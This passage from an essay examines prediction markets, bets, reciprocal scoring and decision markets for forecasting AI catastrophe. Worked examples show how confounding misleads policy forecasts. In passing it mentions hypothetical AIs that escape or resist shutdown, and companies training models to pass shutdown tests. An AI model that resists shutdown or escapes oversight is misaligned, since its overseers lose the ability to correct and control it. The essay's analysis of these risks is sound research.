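It is hard to infer beliefs about extinction from the terms of such a bet, because the terms also depend on the returns the bettors could earn elsewhere. If Caplan and Yudkowsky could each earn 2% a year above inflation, their bet would break even at a 35% chance of extinction. If they could earn 5%, it would break even at 6%. The problem gets worse over longer periods. In return for $100 today, a pessimist who can earn 5% and believes in a 10% chance of extinction would promise to repay up to about $4,100 at the end of 2100. So would someone who thought extinction impossible but expected to earn 5.15%.

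The optimist also has to trust the pessimist to repay. People who expect the world to end have little reason to save, and by 2100 the debt would fall to their heirs. The market could require a deposit, but pessimists cannot spend locked-up money before the catastrophe. These bets therefore work better between people who know each other, or when the pessimist can pledge a house and keep living in it, than on an anonymous market.

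An organiser could in principle attach such a bet to one unscored link, the probability of extinction given that an AI escapes. The bet would be called off unless an AI escaped. If one did, the optimist would pay the pessimist, who would repay ten years later if humanity survived. Each side could use the money it received, but both would have to keep their promises during what might be a severe crisis.

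### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version in which an organiser divides accurate forecasters into two separate teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and the prize shrinks with the squared distance from that median. The organiser can also pay within days.

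The method is meant to work because people who expect the other team to look for the truth should look for it too. But a group can also agree on other answers. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century, who win only if they all agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. If everyone knows that at least one person will always do the careful work, and that careful work leads everyone to the same number, only the last agreement remains stable.

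In the main experiment, 1,284 online participants, randomly divided into three groups, forecast ten quantities for June 30, 2021, including oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases. The Brier group could win prizes for a good Brier score, the reciprocal group could win them for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the control group had no reward for accuracy. On the main measure, the first two groups were almost equally accurate (p = 0.40), and both beat the control group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range each person thought plausible, the Brier group did slightly better than the reciprocal group (p = 0.03).

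This shows that predicting a good panel's forecasts can motivate people about as well as predicting events. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on real outcomes, due within weeks. On an extinction question, neither the panel nor the people predicting it would be scored against a real outcome, so the experiment did not test the case where reciprocal scoring is most needed.

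A second study came closer. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records predicted US deaths from COVID-19 under various policies, with bonuses set by reciprocal scoring. The teams ranked the policies in a very similar order, although they could not communicate. Their combined median forecasts without new policies were 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. Actual deaths were just under 379,000 in 2020 and just under 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. The teams had agreed with each other but made the same large error. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though they put the average difference at only 15%.

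Private knowledge causes a further difficulty, because a forecaster scores best by ignoring a document that the other team will not have seen. Karger and colleagues answer that if each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the document, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But if each has a 1% chance, there is a 61% chance that they all miss it. Unpublished test results at an AI company are more like the second case, so an employee taking part would score best by leaving them out of the forecast.

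The choice of panel matters even more. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament barely influenced each other during four months of discussion, and that the specialists were more worried, especially about AI. An expert who believes the chance of extinction is 17% but has to match a panel at 0.25% should answer 0.25%. An organiser could run a separate pair of teams for each camp, which would encourage careful work within each, but the prizes would not show which camp was right.

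Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend treating such scores as imperfect substitutes for real outcomes. For each long-range question, they would ask forecasters what they believe and what they predict the other team believes. Comparing the two answers would at least show which forecasters expect others to be wrong.

### Markets that settle themselves

A self-resolving market also pays traders without waiting for an outcome. In the simplest version, it closes at a random moment and uses the final price in place of the actual outcome. Traders may therefore bet on where they expect the price to go, regardless of what they believe about the question. *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018) suggests that traders may still answer honestly, because the question is the only thing they can all coordinate on.

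They tested this with six people over ten rounds. In each round, three people traded in an ordinary market and three in a self-resolving one. Both groups estimated the share of black balls in an urn while seeing the colour of one ball a minute. The average squared error was 0.033 in the ordinary markets and 0.012 in the self-resolving ones. Most of that gap came from one round in which the ordinary market went badly wrong. Without that round, the averages are 0.014 and 0.013. A later experiment by Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) also found the two kinds of market practically equal in accuracy.

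These results make self-resolving markets more plausible, but traders can easily coordinate on a question about an urn. In the 2018 experiment, everyone received a stream of relevant evidence, nobody had a stake in a false answer, and the instructions described the final price as the market's judgment of that evidence. In a market on AI extinction, a trader might reasonably expect the last price to reflect a recent headline or the views of whichever camp had more money.

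Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a more careful design:

1. People arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and report their own.
2. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
3. The last few people receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone else earns a reward for moving the forecast closer to the final report.

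The reward is the LMSR payment averaged over the final forecast, so a pessimist can profit without a catastrophe occurring. Suppose b is 100 and someone raises the chance of extinction from 10% to 20%. They gain 8.5 points if the final forecast is 25% and lose 7.7 points if it is 5%.

Placing other forecasters between each scored person and the final reporter limits manipulation. Someone scored against the next forecaster could exaggerate to pull that person's answer in the same direction. The exaggeration has little effect once enough other people have added their own information. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium when there are enough forecasters in between. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody earns a reward because the forecast doesn't improve.

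The proof assumes that people start from the same beliefs and that their private information is independent given the true answer. Neither assumption is realistic for AI risk, where the camps start far apart and mostly read the same research. If most people expect the final reporter to be a sceptic, a worried expert has the same reason to hide their belief as under reciprocal scoring. Srinivasan and colleagues call experiments the most important next step.

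Such a market would be most useful if evidence about AI built up gradually. A ten-year market would score today's forecast against the forecast of someone who had seen ten more years of progress and accidents. This would give traders a reason to anticipate what better-informed people will think, but not to anticipate a catastrophe that came before anyone had learned more, because the market would never reach its final report.

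Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) object in *Evidence Markets* that these markets settle beliefs against other beliefs. In their design, traders submit evidence as well as forecasts, and the market closes after a set number of pieces of evidence. It then picks an answer at random, with higher odds for answers that more of the evidence supports. Their main example compares two language models on a task, and each piece of evidence is a test question with a known answer. The method might suit a narrow question in a risk network, such as which of two models more often resists shutdown.

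This method is much harder to apply to extinction, because few pieces of evidence clearly support or refute it. The price would also depend on a setting that controls how strongly the random choice favours the better-supported answer. If 70% of the evidence supports "yes" and 30% supports "no", the market could settle on "yes" with a probability of 60% or 88%, depending on that setting. Traders should forecast whichever figure applies, even though neither is the probability of extinction.

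## Why a conditional forecast does not show what a policy would do

Even if an organiser solved the payout problem and every forecast in the market were correct, a government could still misread the forecasts. It might compare the chance of catastrophe if an AI safety law passes with the chance if the law fails, and choose the option with the lower chance, which could be the wrong choice.

### A helpful law that looks harmful

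Suppose AI is equally likely to be very dangerous or only slightly dangerous. Legislators respond to the danger, passing a safety law with 80% probability if it is high and 20% if it is low. The law cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fifth in either case, from 10% to 8% if the danger is high and from 1% to 0.8% if it is low.

| | Law passes | Law fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the danger is high | 80% | 20% |
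| Catastrophe if the danger is high | 8% | 10% |
| Catastrophe if the danger is low | 0.8% | 1% |
| Correct conditional forecast | 6.6% | 2.8% |
| Catastrophe if a coin flip decides the law | 4.4% | 5.5% |

The conditional forecasts come from weighting each risk by the chance that the danger is high or low:

- P(catastrophe | law) = 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 0.8% = 6.6%
- P(catastrophe | no law) = 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%

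The law cuts the risk by a fifth, but in a conditional forecast it appears to more than double the risk, because it mostly passes when the danger is already high. It would have to cut the risk by about two-thirds for the forecast to show no increase.

The last row of the table gives the law's real effect. There, a coin flip decides whether the law passes, so the danger is equally likely to be high either way. Statisticians write the chance of catastrophe if someone makes the law pass as P(catastrophe | do(law)), to distinguish it from the chance after learning that the law has passed. They call the danger a confounder because it affects both whether the law would ordinarily pass and whether a catastrophe happens.

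A confounder can also make a useless safety law look helpful, because the governments that pass it may be the ones that take AI seriously and do many other useful things.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, illustrates the general point with an election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush. In its example, the chance of a nuclear attack on the US is one in three if Clinton wins and one in four if Bush wins, but the choice between them has no effect on the risk. A voter who chose Bush because of these forecasts would therefore not make an attack less likely.

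The blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), gives an example from a play-money market. Its prices implied an 18% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and 5.4% if it did not. Dynomight thought that traders probably expected a no-fly zone to cause escalation. But a declaration would also have been evidence that NATO's leaders were aggressive and might take other dangerous steps, and the prices do not show how much of the difference came from each.

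### Arrows that are not causes

A Bayesian network does not necessarily solve this problem. Its arrows resemble a diagram of causes, but a market only needs them to give the right probabilities. In Chen, Goel and Pennock's network for a knockout tournament, the arrows run backwards from the final. If Duke wins the final, it must have won its semi-final, so the network is right to raise the semi-final forecast to 100%. But disqualifying Duke's opponent and giving Duke the trophy would not change who won the semi-final.

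The arrow between the danger and the law can also be reversed. In one network, the arrow runs from the danger to the law, which has an 80% chance of passing if the danger is high and 20% if it is low. In another, the arrow runs from the law to the danger, which has an 80% chance of being high if the law passes and 20% if it doesn't. Both networks give every combination of answers the same probability, so every bet has the same price in both. But someone who read the second network as causal would conclude that vetoing the law would make AI less dangerous.

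No amount of trading can show which diagram is causal, so whoever builds a network for policy advice has to decide which arrows represent causes and defend those choices with evidence from outside the market.

### The dispute over decision markets

Robin Hanson has argued for 30 years that organisations should use conditional forecasts to make decisions. A decision market estimates an outcome, such as a company's share price, conditional on each option. Hanson calls the use of these markets by governments "futarchy". *My Best Idea* (Hanson, 2026) bases the case for them on two older ideas, that speculative markets are good at combining information and that information is valuable mainly when it improves a decision. Hanson considers decision markets his idea with the largest expected impact, though organisations have only begun to try them in the last few years.

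According to notes from Open Philanthropy (2014), Hanson wanted to start with markets on the share prices of Fortune 500 companies, conditional on whether the chief executive left in the next quarter. He guessed that setting up these markets would cost about $1 million. This would be a much easier trial than AI policy because there are hundreds of similar companies, the decisions are clear and the results come fairly quickly.

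*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (Dynomight, 2025) objects that such markets estimate the wrong quantity. In its example, traders might expect Tesla's shares to do badly if the board fired Elon Musk, even if they thought a new chief executive would be slightly better. The firing could confirm rumours that the board's chair hated Musk and was willing to damage the company to hurt him.

Letting the market make the decision does not necessarily help. Suppose a bent coin lands heads either 20% or 60% of the time, with both equally likely, so its overall chance of heads is 40%. A contract pays $1 for heads, but the organiser will scan the coin first and cancel the bet unless heads is more likely than tails. Buyers should pay up to 60 cents, since they get their money back if the chance of heads is 20%. Dynomight argues that a market which cancels bets at low prices acts as a weaker version of this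 scan.

The effect can even reverse the ranking of two options. In one example, traders bet on whether each of two coins would land heads if flipped. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price and cancel bets on the other. On present knowledge, coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but a trader who expects others to discover which way coin B lands should pay more for B, because the bet will probably stand only if B always lands heads.

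Manifold user Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and revealed the truth about coin B a day before trading closed. Before the announcement, traders bid B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* also describes the test.

Dynomight also proved that no payout formula can fix the problem if the market always cancels bets when the final price is too low. Two traders may agree about every case in which their bets would stand but disagree about those in which the market would cancel them. Both will then expect the same return from any given bid, so their bids cannot reveal the disagreement.

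In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices in the coin examples are badly biased, but attributes the bias to the order of events. Traders set a price, then new information comes out, and then someone uses that information to decide. He argues that the bias disappears if no new information can affect the decision after traders set the price. He had already listed "decision selection bias" as a potential problem in *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides from 2002.

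The law example shows why he is right in principle. If legislators based their votes only on a published test result, traders who had seen the result would learn nothing more about the danger from the vote. The two forecasts would then differ only by the law's effect, even if nobody knew how high the danger was.

Hanson also thinks the bias is seldom serious. His *Decision Selection Bias* describes a board that knows exactly what its company would be worth with and without its chief executive, while traders know only the range of possibilities. In the worst case, the market favours keeping an executive whom the board should dismiss, given what the traders know. Hanson then varies the relationship between the two values and finds that the market's advice is usually right. But these hypothetical cases don't show how often real decisions resemble the worst one. Governments are likely to pass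 AI laws because they have learned of a danger, so the starting assumption for AI policy should be that the bias is present.

### Adding the common cause

The most obvious repair is to make the danger a question in the network. The organiser could then read off the risk with and without the law at each level of danger, and weight both by the overall chance of that level:

P(catastrophe | do(law)) = P(high) × P(catastrophe | law, high) + P(low) × P(catastrophe | law, low)

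This correctly gives 4.4% with the law and 5.5% without it. It works only if the network includes every important common cause. Nobody can observe "the danger" directly, so a network would have to use a substitute, such as whether an independent laboratory finds that a leading model resists shutdown.

Substitutes have to be very accurate. If the test is right about the danger 80% of the time, and legislators still respond to the danger itself, the corrected forecasts are 6.0% with the law and 3.5% without, so the law still looks harmful. The test would have to be correct about 96% of the time for the law to look even slightly helpful.

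Adding more questions can also make the estimate worse. Dynomight points out that the organiser must control for anything that influences both the policy and the outcome, but not for anything the policy affects. If the law works by making companies delay unsafe systems, comparing only cases with the same number of delays would hide its benefit.

A limited version of this repair is feasible for AI policy. An organiser can add questions on public incidents, test results and the party in power, and show how the estimate changes with each addition, but what legislators learn in private will still be missing.

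### Trading just before the vote

Hanson's preferred solution is to leave as little time as possible for new information to arrive. He suggests announcing the time of the decision, taking prices from a short period just before it, and paying more for information shortly before that period begins. He also suggests letting people who know what the decision-makers know trade.

A scheduled vote in a legislature suits this plan fairly well. Bills can fail and come back, but Hanson would handle this by holding a new market before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options. A forecast conditional on rejecting a bill for good would then be separate from one conditional on postponing it.

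The remaining difficulty is information that legislators have and traders don't. Suppose traders have learned almost everything the legislators know, so that the law has a 55% chance of passing if the danger is high and a 45% chance if it is low. The forecasts become 4.8% with the law and 5.1% without it. The law then appears to reduce the risk by 0.3 percentage points, when it actually reduces it by 1.1. If the two probabilities were 60% and 40%, the law would look harmful again.

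Letting insiders trade would reduce this error, but officials could hardly bet on classified briefings, and AI companies would not want employees betting on unpublished test results. Timing also cannot remove the error from the forecasts that a long-range network needs most. If a question is about a licensing law that might pass by 2035, new evidence has years to influence the legislators after the forecast is made.

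### Deciding by lottery

Making the decision at random removes the confounder. In one scheme that Dynomight describes, the decision-maker rolls a 20-sided die. On a 1 to 19, the market cancels all bets and the decision-maker is free to choose. On a 20, the bets stand and the decision-maker flips a coin to decide. Traders would then have to forecast the last row of the table, 4.4% and 5.5%, and the government could use those forecasts in the 95% of cases where it is free to choose.

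A lottery is also necessary because, without one, an expert can sometimes profit from a dishonest forecast. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who hires whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives A a 60% chance and B 80%. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B, the market cancels the bets on A, and the expert earns nothing. If the expert instead pushes B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A. With b at 100, the expert can expect to gain 2.2 points for raising A's forecast to 70%, and the market cancels the dishonest bet on B.

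*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) proves that a decision market can reward honest forecasts about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The organiser also has to divide each score by the chance that the option would be chosen. The paper compares this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per test. Students will prepare equally for all the questions if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked.

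The chance can be small, but an option with a 1% chance needs scores 100 times as large, which raises the sponsor's maximum loss on a question that starts at 50% from 69 points to about 6,900. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that traders' rewards also become very variable. A commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* suggests running 1,000 markets and announcing that all but one, chosen at random, will cancel their bets, so traders could use the same money in every market. That might suit an agency that makes thousands of similar decisions, but countries pass few AI laws.

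The laboratory evidence on whether traders respond to these incentives is mixed. ElKashef (2023), in *An Experimental Analysis of Information Aggregation in Decision Markets*, found that decision markets combined private information, and that the rule for choosing the option affected how well they did so. In an earlier experiment by Forsell, which ElKashef reviews, markets with and without a proper lottery were about equally accurate, and both did worse than an ordinary prediction market. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* describes two online experiments in which people traded with a market maker for eight rounds, either alone or alongside one other trader. ElKashef reports that people manipulated the forecasts only when they traded alone. Links in an AI network that attract a single trader would be easiest to manipulate.

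Hanson proposes a lottery that randomly rejects only 5% of the changes a government would otherwise adopt. A reader asked whether the market would also need a separate forecast for random rejections, and in the law example it would. The chance of catastrophe is 8.2% after a random rejection and 6.6% after the law passes, which correctly shows that the law cuts the risk by a fifth. If the market groups random rejections with ordinary failures to pass, its forecast without the law is only 3.1%, so the law still looks harmful.

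Each time legislators wanted this law, the 5% lottery would add about 0.08 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. No government is likely to accept that, or to tell voters that it had discarded a safety law at random. For elections, Hanson has suggested replacing the lottery with a rule that bets stand only if the vote is very close, and the result therefore nearly random. This rule could work for a bill too, but a law that passes by one vote may be easier to repeal or weaken than one with broad support.

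Lotteries are much more practical for smaller decisions. A regulator could choose at random which companies to inspect first, and traders could forecast serious incidents at inspected and uninspected companies over the next year. Dynomight suggests taking bets on the results of a hundred expensive experiments, funding a random 5% of them to settle the bets, and using the forecasts for the rest to decide what else to fund. A funder of AI safety research could do this now. The results would show whether inspections or training methods reduce incidents, but someone would still have to judge what that means for the risk of catastrophe.

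### Forecasts for people who are not choosing

Although 6.6% is misleading as a guide to the law's effect, it is the right forecast for someone who has no say in the law, such as an insurer or a foreign government. They should put the chance of catastrophe at 4.7% before the vote and raise it to 6.6% after learning that the law has passed, because legislators have probably seen evidence of danger.

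A warning sign, like the revenue question in the conditional trees study, can be useful for forecasting without being a cause of catastrophe. But it can become less informative once people try to control it. If companies train their models to pass a particular shutdown test, passing it will be less reassuring than it was when forecasters estimated the link between the test and catastrophe.

Conditional forecasts can also show where people disagree, if the organiser asks for enough of them. A critic might think that the safety law does nothing, and that the danger has a 62% chance of being high if the law passes and 20% if it fails. The critic would then forecast a 6.6% chance of catastrophe with the law and 2.8% without it, as would a supporter who believes the figures in the table. The two would seem to agree, but if the organiser also asked for the chance of catastrophe if the danger is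 high and the law passes, the supporter would say 8% and the critic 10%.
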